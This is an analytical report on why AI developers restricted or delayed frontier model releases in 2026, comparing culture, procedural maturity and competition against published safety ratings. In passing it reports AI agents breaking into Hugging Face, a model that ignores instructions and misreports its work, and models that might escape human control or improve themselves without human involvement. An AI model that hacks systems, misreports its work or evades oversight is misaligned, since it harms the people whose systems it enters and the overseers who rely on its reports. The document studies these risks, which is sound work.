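Anthropic did not give way on everything that month. It refused to let the Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department responded by cutting its use of Claude and labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. Anthropic therefore kept one commitment at a price while loosening another because of its rivals. (The price was lower than it first looked, since Claude rose to the top of Apple's download charts within days.)

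### Clauses that let safeguards depend on rivals

Other developers also tied their safeguards to what competitors do. Williams and colleagues, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit, found clauses that do this in the frameworks of at least six of the thirteen organisations that had published a framework by October 2025.

OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. If another developer releases a model at OpenAI's High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to prove it. These conditions make the clause harder to use than Anthropic's February 2026 wording.

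Google wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of certain protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September 2025 but kept a provision allowing it to adjust its security levels if a model is no more capable than public models with weaker security. Meta's 2025 framework counted a model as critical only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". On a literal reading, a Meta model could stop being critical once a rival released an equally capable one. Microsoft and Amazon compared their models with tools already available, which may include competitors' models. Google and Meta have since revised their frameworks.

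The argument for these clauses, similar to the reasoning behind DeepSeek's levels, is that strict safeguards take time and money but prevent little misuse if attackers can get an equally capable model elsewhere. Companies may also fear that careful developers will fall behind careless ones, though Williams and colleagues note that this reason appears in none of the frameworks.

GovAI replies that a company can rarely know enough to use such a clause safely. The company would have to establish that the rival's model is that dangerous, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would leave the total risk about the same. Companies struggle to establish how dangerous even their own models are. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards without having determined whether the model needed them. Comparing safeguards is harder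 still, because developers keep some of theirs private.

Whether a second unsafe model adds to total risk depends on the kind of harm. The risk of deliberate misuse stays the same only if the attacker knows about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gains nothing from using both. Accidents, such as bad medical advice, become more common as more people use an unsafe model, so a second one adds harm even if the first is already on sale. A second model also adds to the risk of losing control. If two models each have an independent 1 percent chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is about 2 percent.

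Williams and colleagues also warn that small steps add up. In a hypothetical example, if five developers in turn each loosened their safeguards enough to raise total risk by 10 percent, which each considered minor, total risk would end up 61 percent higher. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival would slow this process but not stop it, because developers could still lower their safeguards to just above those of the least careful one. The brief adds that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules by pointing out that a competitor had killed more people.

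GovAI's argument is strongest for accidents and loss of control. It is weaker for hacking, the danger behind most of the 2026 restrictions, because skilled attackers probably know which models are best and can switch between them. The clauses also make release decisions harder to explain. A developer that lowers its safeguards under one of them is following its own framework, so its compliance doesn't rule out competitive pressure as the cause.

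### What Anthropic held back in November

Amodei announced the delay on 30 November in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, from November to January. It would use the time to protect the new model's weights from theft and improve the model's alignment, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei described the decision as proactive and not a response to any incident.

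Anthropic had also "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it improved its misuse classifiers, according to a statement by Amodei quoted in Johnson (2026), *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. The pause delayed some launches. Anthropic had also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing.

Several news reports treated the two measures as one. The six-week delay applies to a model that Anthropic had not begun to train, so it is not a restricted release. The hold on general release probably covers finished models, which would make it a restricted release, and Anthropic gave a reason when it announced the hold. The passage Johnson quotes does not include a model name or a start date. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so either the hold began after that or the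 company did not count those updates as new frontier models.

Amodei announced a third measure, aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors without human involvement. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require a similar wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. He compares it to the control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

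### What changed between February and November

Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in late May, according to InterCapital's *meet the father of claude*. That growth means the company can better afford to lose some sales by delaying, but it would also lose more sales with each week of delay.

Anthropic's lead over rivals probably shrank. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October Amodei defended the company's record by saying it had held back Mythos for four months. He seems to have counted from February, when staff first had the model. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes his view that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. By late November Google said that its newest model ranked first on an index of coding agents.

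The February policy allowed Anthropic to continue training if it believed it no longer had a significant lead. It nevertheless delayed training in November, perhaps because it thought it was still well ahead or because it chose to do more than the policy required, as it had with Mythos Preview in April.

AI was also speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's researchers, who worked inside the company from August to October, estimated that its models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed around 80 percent of the gain to Anthropic's use of AI. Weeks before the November essay, Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates research, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). If meeting that threshold required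 the company to improve its security first, the delay would support the maturity explanation, much as OpenAI's August restrictions did. But Amodei presented the delay as a choice "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", as quoted in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026).

He had explained his change of mind in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). One reason was the acceleration, which he dated to roughly that summer. The other was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He wanted every developer to act as though its own agents had caused the incident.

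Amodei also argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones available then. By 2026, he argued, researchers could learn a great deal from existing models, so extra time was more useful. By this reasoning, Anthropic could have changed its decision between February and November without changing its values.

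The September plan still depended heavily on other companies. Anthropic committed itself only to the first of the plan's three steps, admitting outside evaluators. The second and third steps were coordination among developers in democratic countries and coordination with authoritarian governments. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would not sacrifice "commercial advantage", which implies that he expected a slowdown by Anthropic alone to sacrifice it. The November delay did not depend on what rivals did, whereas in June, according to Tech Trenches, the company had offered to slow down only if every rival did the same.

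### Jacob Coxon and the dissent inside Anthropic

Some of Anthropic's staff had been pressing for more caution. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned in September over safety concerns and, according to NDTV, left before his equity vested. Anthropic researchers also warned publicly that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, days before Amodei's first essay appeared, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*.

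Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that several prominent safety researchers broke with Anthropic in the following months, some arguing that it had pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement. Days before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that the company was not a safe AI lab. On the first day of trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters, and Coxon spoke to them.

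This evidence about Anthropic's culture is mixed. Researchers raised their concerns, and the company later did part of what they wanted. But if leaders listen well, people should rarely need to resign or go to the press. The timing fits dissent having influenced the decision, but it fits equally well with leaders having reached the same view from the same events.

Such dissent is also a commercial problem for Anthropic. In Part 2, Amodei writes that many of the thousands of people the company has recruited chose it because of one of its responsible practices. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was, and says those companies usually become much more interested in it. He calls this a "Race to the Top". This competition for staff can also work against Anthropic if its safety researchers leave in protest.

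### The stock market listing and the prospectus

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, after a record $81 billion offering. The company's value reached $2 trillion that day and later settled at around $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

The essay came eleven days later, but Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in its prospectus. In the version filed on 26 October, it told investors that it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. Anthropic therefore decided on the delay and disclosed it when it had most reason to promise fast growth, which is evidence against the suspicion that it waited until it had the money before slowing down. The delay was probably real, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal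 risk. Tech Trenches, which quotes the passage, complains that the company presented the same fact to investors as a risk and later to the public as leadership, which is a fair criticism of the publicity.

Anthropic also warned in the prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce its revenue. The quoted passages include no estimate of the loss, and companies list almost every conceivable risk in a prospectus, so the warning is little help in judging how much a delayed model costs.

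### How costly the delay was

Whether the delay was a costly signal depends largely on how much six weeks matter. Amodei called them "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If "a few months" means three, six weeks is nearly half the gap between American rivals. It is also 12 to 23 percent of the gap with China. If METR is right about the acceleration, developers made as much progress in six weeks of late 2026 as they would have in about twelve at the previous year's rate, at least on well-specified tasks.

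These figures are based on the assumption that a model started six weeks late will also be finished six weeks late, but it may not be. According to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic used some of the time to improve its training data and to assess new algorithms before adopting them. Better preparation could shorten the training or produce a better model, either of which would recover part of the company's loss. Anthropic could also use the idle computers for other work.

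Much of Anthropic's capability research could continue, because the delay applied to pretraining the next generation of models and not to improving the current one. The 14-day rule covers only the newest model, so researchers can keep using its predecessor, and Claude was already writing more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged into its systems. The 14-day wait is also less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants Congress to require. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety research and is therefore exempt.

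The same newsletter objects that no outsider saw the original November date or will see training begin in January. Evaluators working inside Anthropic might be able to confirm both, but until they do, the public has only the company's statements and the prospectus.

The transfer of staff may be the signal that requires the greater sacrifice. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. It was moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior leaders of capability research. Such people are scarce, and hundreds of colleagues would know if the transfers had not happened.

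Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the essay, but the rise is poor evidence of what the delay cost the company. MSCI, an index provider, was adding the stock to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced some funds to buy it. Rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption had also circulated over the weekend. And anyone who had read the prospectus already knew about the delay.

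Competitive pressure does not explain the delay well. OpenAI and Google had both released new models in mid-November, so Anthropic's main rivals were not waiting for it. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay supporting limits on superintelligence on 30 November, but Tech Trenches notes that they set no threshold or timetable. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of all the large developers, says he thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite a short-term disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced to act by circumstances in ways outsiders can't easily see.

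### Whether the proposed laws would protect incumbents

Amodei used the essay to propose a federal law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside each company. It would also limit recursive self-improvement and let regulators block models whose safeguards had not kept up with their capabilities. Some critics think the law would benefit Anthropic, and if they are right, a six-week delay might have been a small sacrifice for promoting it.

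Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, argued that such rules let the leading companies write the terms and keep others out. Tech Trenches argues that a company that has just raised $81 billion can easily pay for government testing and a wait of two or three months, while a challenger would face the same costs with far less money. In October 2025, before either essay appeared, David Sacks accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, disagreed with Sacks and judged that Clark and Amodei were not faking their concern.

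In his September essay, Amodei mentions the charge of regulatory capture only as something Anthropic has put up with for supporting regulation. The terms he proposed in November answer the charge better. The law would apply only to developers at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would be exempt. States could pass stricter rules in most areas, and a company that complied could still be sued for harm it caused. A company trying to use regulation to protect itself would more likely ask for one weak national rule and protection from lawsuits. A limit on recursive self-improvement would also slow whichever developer was furthest ahead, giving the others time to catch up.

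Those terms do not help a challenger just reaching the frontier, which would take on the burdens as it began to threaten the leaders. In October, Politico reported on a different proposal, a draft bill that Anthropic had been privately pitching in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. After critics objected, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would revise the language on state law. Amodei's support for stricter state rules in November may have been partly a response to that criticism.

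## What safety ratings measure about culture and maturity

A release decision usually has several possible causes, so a separate measure of how careful each company is would help explain it. Two ratings come close to providing one. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine developers on their overall safety practices in July, and a study first published in December 2025 scored the written safety frameworks of twelve companies. Anthropic came first in both, and the three companies behind the best-known restrictions of 2026 took the top three places in the index. But both ratings mostly measure procedures and publications, and they capture little of a company's safety culture.

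### How the index grades companies

The institute gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research papers, press reports and its own survey. Almost half of the survey's 35 questions were about whistleblowing policies. The institute grouped the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for AI that could escape human control), governance, and information sharing. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, then graded the companies in the domains they knew best.

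The reviewers could weight the indicators within a domain as they liked. The institute averaged their grades for each domain and then averaged the six domain grades. On its scale, an A is 4.0, a C is 2.0 and an F is 0.

| Company | Index score | Answered the survey | Framework study | Restriction of its own announced in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | Yes | 34% | Mythos Preview |
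| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | Yes | 33% | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | Yes | 20% | Gemini 4 Argon |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | Yes | 21% | Muse, mentioned after the delay |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | Yes | Not covered | GLM-5.3, for two weeks |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | No | Not covered | Qwen4-Max, trained to be worse at attacks |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | No | 16% | None known |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | No | Not covered | None, but rules for future models |
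| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | No | Not covered | None known |

Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview by the cut-off date, but every other restriction in the table became public later. The other companies' grades are therefore rather like forecasts, since the reviewers could not have rewarded decisions they had not heard of. None of the 37 indicators covers whether a company has withheld or delayed a model. Reviewers may still have given Anthropic some credit for Mythos, but Anthropic had already led the previous edition, in December 2025. The Future of Life Institute still listed the summer edition on its home page in early December 2026, so there were no newer grades to compare with the autumn's decisions.

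Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several prominent reviewers share its worries. A worried panel probably grades every company lower, which would affect the grades more than the ranking. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the reviewers disagreed. Their disagreement matters little when comparing Anthropic with Mistral, but it matters a good deal for Z.ai and Alibaba, whose scores differ by only 0.01.

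### One indicator of culture among 37

The institute's six domains do not separate culture from maturity. Sorted by what each one measures, the 37 indicators divide roughly as follows.

| What the indicators measure | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Safety culture | 1 | Whether employees feel able to report safety concerns |
| Safety maturity | 16 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, risk thresholds, monitoring of models inside the company |
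| Disclosure | 9 | Publishing a model's standing instructions, reporting incidents, answering the institute's survey |
| Model behaviour and harm | 5 | Scores on safety benchmarks, record of serious incidents |
| Commitments, policy positions and outside support | 6 | Signing the EU code, lobbying on safety laws, military work, support for outside researchers |

Several indicators could go in another row. For instance, the risk governance indicator mostly covers who owns a risk and who oversees those owners, but its definition also includes a "safety-oriented culture". Moving it to the culture row would raise that row's count to two.

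Only one indicator is mainly about culture, and it is one of four in the governance domain. If the reviewers weighted those four equally, it contributed one twenty-fourth of a company's overall score, or about 4 percent. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its focus on practices it can document "may undervalue crucial but hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture".

The reviewers' comments on the whistleblowing indicator are more useful than its weight suggests. Meta's policy scored reasonably well, but the panel marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that stops someone from criticising a company, and for other cases of suppressing dissent. The reviewers also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba had not followed their policies. These companies have a procedure that people may still have reason not to use, which would suggest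 maturity without a matching safety culture.

The evidence is patchy, though. The Alibaba case concerned retaliation over a report of sexual assault, which may reflect how the company handles complaints but has no direct connection with AI risk. At DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai, the panel found neither a published policy nor any reported retaliation, and its members disagreed about how to treat that. Employees may stay silent because they have nothing to complain about or because they are afraid.

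### What companies write about their own culture

The framework study instead looked for culture in the companies' own policies. It scored each framework from 0 to 100 percent on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for the Canadian developer Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

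Three of the criteria concern risk culture: the tone that leaders set, whether awareness of risk is part of daily work, and whether staff can speak up. On risk awareness in daily work, 8 of the 12 companies scored 10 percent or lower. The chip maker NVIDIA did best, with 75 percent, because its framework describes regular safety drills and interviews with engineers about early signs of danger. On speaking up, Anthropic scored 90 percent, partly because it promises that staff can report breaches of its policy anonymously. OpenAI scored 25 percent because its framework mentions a whistleblower policy but contains no promise to protect people from retaliation.

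The scores for xAI show the weakness of this method. xAI scored higher than Google DeepMind on the tone set by leaders (50 percent to 10) and on risk governance as a whole (16 percent to 12). The index's reviewers ranked them the other way, giving Google a C- for governance and xAI an F, and found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

The two ratings differ because the framework study takes each document at face value. xAI's framework states that the company takes safety seriously and describes the dangers of advanced AI, while Google's has little of the kind. xAI also got 50 percent for culture in daily work, in part because it wrote that it might survey employees about important future developments in AI. The researchers knew the limits of this approach and note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework had committed it to sharing test results.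 If a company can raise its culture score by adding a paragraph to its framework, the score mainly measures how the framework is written.

The same method is better suited to measuring maturity, because a written rule about who approves a release is part of a mature procedure. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50 percent for their rules on whether to go ahead with developing or releasing a model. But a clear rule evidently does not lead to a published decision by itself. Meta scored 75 percent, as high as Anthropic and OpenAI, but the only restriction it announced in 2026 was a vaguely described delay.

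### The EU's signs of a healthy risk culture

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice has a list that gets closer to culture than either rating. Its safety chapter commits companies to promoting a healthy risk culture among the people who manage the most serious risks, and it offers examples of what would indicate one:

- Leaders explain the company's safety framework clearly to staff.
- People can discuss and challenge decisions about serious risks.
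- Those who assess risks have enough independence to be unbiased, and their incentives discourage excessive risk-taking.
- Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know where to take them and understand the framework.
- Staff actually use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on what they report.
- The company tells staff about its whistleblower policy every year and makes the policy easy to find.
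- It does not retaliate against people who give the authorities information about such risks.

The yearly reminder is a procedure that a company with a poor culture could easily follow. The survey results and the use of reporting channels are much closer to culture in the sense used here, because they concern whether people raise worries and whether anyone responds. Both would be hard to interpret alone, since an unused channel is as ambiguous as an absence of complaints, and a survey of all staff may miss what happens among the few people who decide on a launch.

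These are also only examples, with no minimum score attached. A signatory could run excellent surveys for years without outsiders learning the results.

### Once in 84

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the three large developers that formally announced restrictions on leading models, and they are also the top three of the nine in the index. There are 84 ways to choose three companies from nine:

(9 × 8 × 7) ÷ (3 × 2 × 1) = 84.

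If restrictions had nothing to do with grades, the three would turn out to be the top three only once in 84 times. Coincidence is therefore a poor explanation. (The figure is not the probability that the link is a coincidence, which would also depend on how plausible a link seemed beforehand.)

The count of three is debatable, because Z.ai announced its delay of GLM-5.3 in advance and gave reasons. With Z.ai included, the four companies rank first, second, third and fifth. Of the 126 possible groups of four, only the top four would rank higher, so a group picked at random would rank at least this high once in 63 times. If Meta's belated remark about Muse also counts, the five companies are the top five, which would happen by chance once in 126 times.

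The association is a little weaker in the framework study, where the original three companies rank first, second and fifth out of twelve. Three companies picked at random would have an equal or lower sum of ranks one time in 55. This confirmation is not fully independent, because the index uses much the same risk-management criteria in its domain on frameworks.

The association between high safety ratings and published restrictions is probably real, but it doesn't show that a better safety culture, or even better procedures, caused the restrictions. At least three other differences between the companies could explain the association.

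### Stronger models

The companies with the highest safety ratings also build the most capable models. The Future of Life Institute's top four for safety, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, are also the companies it describes as racing hardest towards the frontier. A company with a stronger model is more likely to have something that needs restricting. It probably also has more money for testing, and laws such as California's SB 53 make the largest developers publish documents that earn credit in the index. Capability could therefore raise both a company's safety grade and the number of releases it restricts, even if neither affects the other.

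Developers rank slightly differently on capability than on safety. In early September, Google's best model was still less capable than Meta's, although Google had a much better safety grade. Google then caught up with Argon, and restricted that model. Capability explains the timing at least as well as Google's safety grade, which was already a C in December 2025.

### Closed models

The top three companies also sell closed models, while four of the bottom five (Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral) are known for open-weight models. One of the 37 indicators covers whether a developer stops customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is hardly possible with open weights. Open weights also leave fewer ways to restrict a release, so the business choice to release them can both lower a developer's grade and reduce the number of restriction decisions it publishes.

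Mistral defended its open models to Axios by saying that the businesses using them can add whatever controls they need. It said there is also a risk in a few companies deciding privately what is safe for everyone, and that independent scrutiny of open models helps check that risk. The index gives some credit for this kind of openness, because its indicator on support for outside safety research counts access to models. Keeping models closed does not guarantee a good grade, since xAI, whose leading models are closed, scored lower than Z.ai and Alibaba.

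### Credit for publishing

The most serious problem is that publishing raises a company's score on the index, and outsiders can count only the restrictions that companies publish. Part of the association between scores and restrictions may exist because some companies are more willing than others to talk about safety.

Removing the domain on information sharing does not solve this. Averaging the letter grades for the other five domains leaves the top four companies in the same order, and only Z.ai and Alibaba change places. But reviewers also relied on company disclosures to grade those five domains. The institute concedes that it is difficult to tell a company with poor transparency from one with poor practices, and that it has to assume official reports are true.

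The survey gives similar evidence. The five companies that answered it are exactly the top five, another result that would occur by chance once in 126 times. Answering is itself one of the index's indicators, and the answers are used as evidence for others. But a company with good practices also has more reason to answer, so the pattern does not prove that not answering lowered any company's grade. xAI did not respond, for the first time since the index began, and fell from fourth place to seventh. Reviewers also criticised it for gaps in its testing and for sexualised images of real people, including children, that users had made with its Grok model. Mistral did not answer either, although the institute's president, Max Tegmark, told AFP that the institute had contacted the company "many, many times", according to NDTV.

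The ratings may also change what they measure. In its summary of the index, the Future of Life Institute says it wants to create "reputational pressure" on companies to meet higher standards, and Tegmark told Axios that its survey was already affecting internal discussions. If he is right, some companies will improve their procedures and others will just publish more, and both groups would get better grades.

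### Falling grades and weaker pledges

OpenAI and Z.ai both held back models soon after their safety grades fell, which would be surprising if a better grade made a company more likely to restrict its models. The index's scorecard shows OpenAI falling from a C+ to a C in July. Within about a month, OpenAI had paused some of its training and put Astra under stricter controls, and in September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Z.ai fell from a D to a D- in the same edition and delayed GLM-5.3 in August.

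OpenAI's fall in grade may only reflect rounding. Its score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+, and the Future of Life Institute calls the same score a C+ elsewhere in its report. The grades for separate domains are more informative, because the overall grade doesn't show OpenAI's strength in risk assessment. OpenAI took the lead in that domain in the July edition, and reviewers praised the breadth of its tests and its use of outside testers. Its own tests prompted the August controls on Astra, as the maturity explanation would predict.

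Reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause, as Anthropic did in February. These are also the top four companies in the index, a match that would again occur by chance once in 126 times. The reasoning that links high grades to restrictions would also link them to retreating from pledges. More likely, these companies stand out because only a company that has made a pledge can weaken it, and those with the most detailed policies had the most to take back. Restrictions may follow a similar pattern, since only a company with a dangerous model has a reason to announce one.

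Russell inferred from the weaker pledges that companies were planning to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so", as he put it in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's website. Two months later OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and in November Anthropic put a hold on new frontier releases, both contrary to his prediction. Written pledges became weaker in the same year that published restrictions became more common, so a rating based largely on written policy would have been a poor guide to that change.

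## Which evidence would tell the explanations apart

Safety ratings cannot show why a company restricted a particular model, so the evidence has to come from the cases. The table compares each case with the three explanations. "Fits" means the explanation would have predicted what happened, and "does not fit" means it would have predicted something else. "Silent" means it predicts nothing either way, or outsiders lack the facts to apply it. Maturity fits only where a written rule or an established procedure accounts for the decision.

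| Case | Culture | Maturity | Competition | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Fits | Does not fit | Silent | A few people decided, without a framework |
| First Claude, 2022 | Fits | Silent | Fits | Anthropic gave up being first, then launched after a rival had |
| Anthropic drops its pause pledge, February | Does not fit | Silent | Fits | The new wording depends on Anthropic's lead |
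| Mythos Preview, April | Fits | Does not fit | Fits | No rule required it, and Anthropic was ahead |
| Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Silent | Silent | Silent | The government ordered one restriction and requested the other |
| Disclosure of testing accidents | Fits | Silent | Silent | Anthropic and Google judged similar behaviour by different standards |
| OpenAI's training pause, August | Silent | Fits | Does not fit | It followed an incident review, while rivals carried on |
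| GPT-6 Astra, September | Silent | Fits | Silent | The model reached a level OpenAI had defined in advance |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Fits | Does not fit | Silent | Leaders judged the model unfit without a set score |
| Gemini 4 Argon, September | Silent | Silent | Fits | Rivals had already done the same, and the wait was short |
| Muse, September | Silent | Silent | Silent | Meta gave no version, date or test result |
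| GLM-5.3, August | Silent | Does not fit | Silent | A low-rated developer restricted a model, at little cost |
| Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot, autumn | Silent | Silent | Silent | Draft export rules could explain the announcements |
| DeepSeek's policy, December | Silent | Silent | Fits | Its levels move with rivals' models |
| xAI and Mistral | Silent | Silent | Silent | Outsiders don't know whether they had anything to restrict |

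Some of these entries are debatable. For example, GPT-6.1 Astra would also have been a poor product, which weakens the case for culture as the explanation. A "fits" is weak evidence when another explanation also fits, as with Mythos Preview. Four rows neither support nor count against any of the explanations, and in most of them better information about the same events would fill the gaps.

### Five tests

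The following tests run from strongest to weakest.

| Test | Culture predicts | Maturity predicts | Competition predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies with equally capable models in the same market | Different decisions, even where neither has a rule | Different decisions where their rules or tests differ | The same decision, unless one has more to lose |
| One company before and after a change | A shift after leaders or influential staff change, often a slow one | A shift soon after a new procedure | A shift when its lead grows or shrinks |
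| Costly restrictions against cheap ones | Some restrictions even at high cost | Restrictions whenever a rule applies, whatever the cost | Mostly cheap restrictions |
| Internal use of a withheld model | Limits on staff too, if the model is dangerous in their hands | Limits on staff where the rules cover them | Full internal use |
| Thresholds fixed before the tests | Some restrictions below the threshold | Restrictions once a model crosses it | Companies loosen thresholds that would hold them back |

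The best test is to compare two companies that release similarly capable models under the same market conditions, because neither capability nor the market could then explain a difference in their decisions. The closest match in 2026 is Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored almost the same on ExploitBench. But they came out nearly three months apart, and the government intervened in between.

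For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR their most capable internal model during the same four weeks. METR was assessing the risk from misaligned AI agents inside the companies, but it could use a similar arrangement to ask all four which finished models they had held back in the past year, for how long and on whose authority. The answers would also reveal restrictions that nobody had published.

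For now, outsiders know much more about some companies than others. METR's *Updates* page lists six reviews of Anthropic's models, monitoring or risk reports between January and early November 2026. It lists two for OpenAI and none devoted to Google, Meta or xAI.

Comparing a company with its earlier self keeps most of its staff and business the same, but companies rarely change one thing at a time. In July, for example, OpenAI put its safety teams under a research executive and had the Hugging Face incident, and within weeks it paused training. Another company can serve as a control. If only OpenAI had become more cautious that summer, a cause inside OpenAI would be more likely. But by late September both OpenAI and Anthropic had briefly paused some work, so they may have been responding to something they shared, such as the year's incidents.

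The clearest before-and-after case is small. After the Australian incident, OpenAI adopted a rule and then reported breaches faster, though outside pressure may have helped. Anthropic's stock market listing may provide a larger case. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* mentions that the shares fell below their offer price in premarket trading on 24 November. If investors stay unhappy and Anthropic still holds models back in 2027, competition will be a poorer explanation of its behaviour.

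### The cost of a restriction

Most of the 2026 restrictions were short. Argon's lasted 13 days and GLM-5.3's two weeks, and Fable 5 came out publicly nine weeks after the Mythos announcement. The competitive pressure explanation predicts short restrictions, but the other explanations would too if engineers needed only a few weeks to improve the safeguards.

A better test would use the loss managers expected from restricting a model when they made the decision, which might be recorded in a sales forecast or a memo to the board. Later sales are a poor substitute, as the case of the first Claude shows. An investigator would need forecasts for many decisions at one company, including decisions to release a model despite a worrying test result. If the company restricted dangerous models when it expected to lose little and released equally dangerous ones when it expected restriction to lose it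 a lot, competition would be the best explanation. If the expected loss made no difference, culture or maturity would be a more likely explanation.

### Whether staff keep using the model

Internal use of a restricted model is a better test of the developer's motives for some dangers than for others. A model skilled at hacking is dangerous mainly when outsiders can use it, so a company sincerely worried about that danger could still let its own staff use the model, as Google did with Argon. A model that ignores instructions and misreports its work is dangerous even on its developer's own network. The test therefore suits GPT-6.1 Astra better than Mythos Preview. If OpenAI's researchers kept using GPT-6.1 Astra freely after the company shelved it, the decision had more to do with customers than with the model's danger.

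Developers can gain a lot from models they do not sell. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports on three unreleased Anthropic models, which finished training between July and October. In informal polls and interviews, staff who used the most capable internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive, on average, as they would have been without AI. That was twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. People are bad at estimating productivity gains, but even with a much smaller one, a company would give up less by withholding a model, because it keeps part of the benefit and its rivals get none.

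The competitive-pressure explanation predicts that a company will use a withheld model as much as it can. Two episodes count against this. OpenAI halted tool use by its most capable models in September, and Anthropic limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing. Both companies gave up some research as a result, though outsiders don't know how much.

### Thresholds fixed before the tests

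A threshold written in advance shows what a developer considered dangerous before it knew what it would lose by being cautious. This test still comes last because the developer sets its own thresholds, judges whether its own models have crossed them, and can change them.

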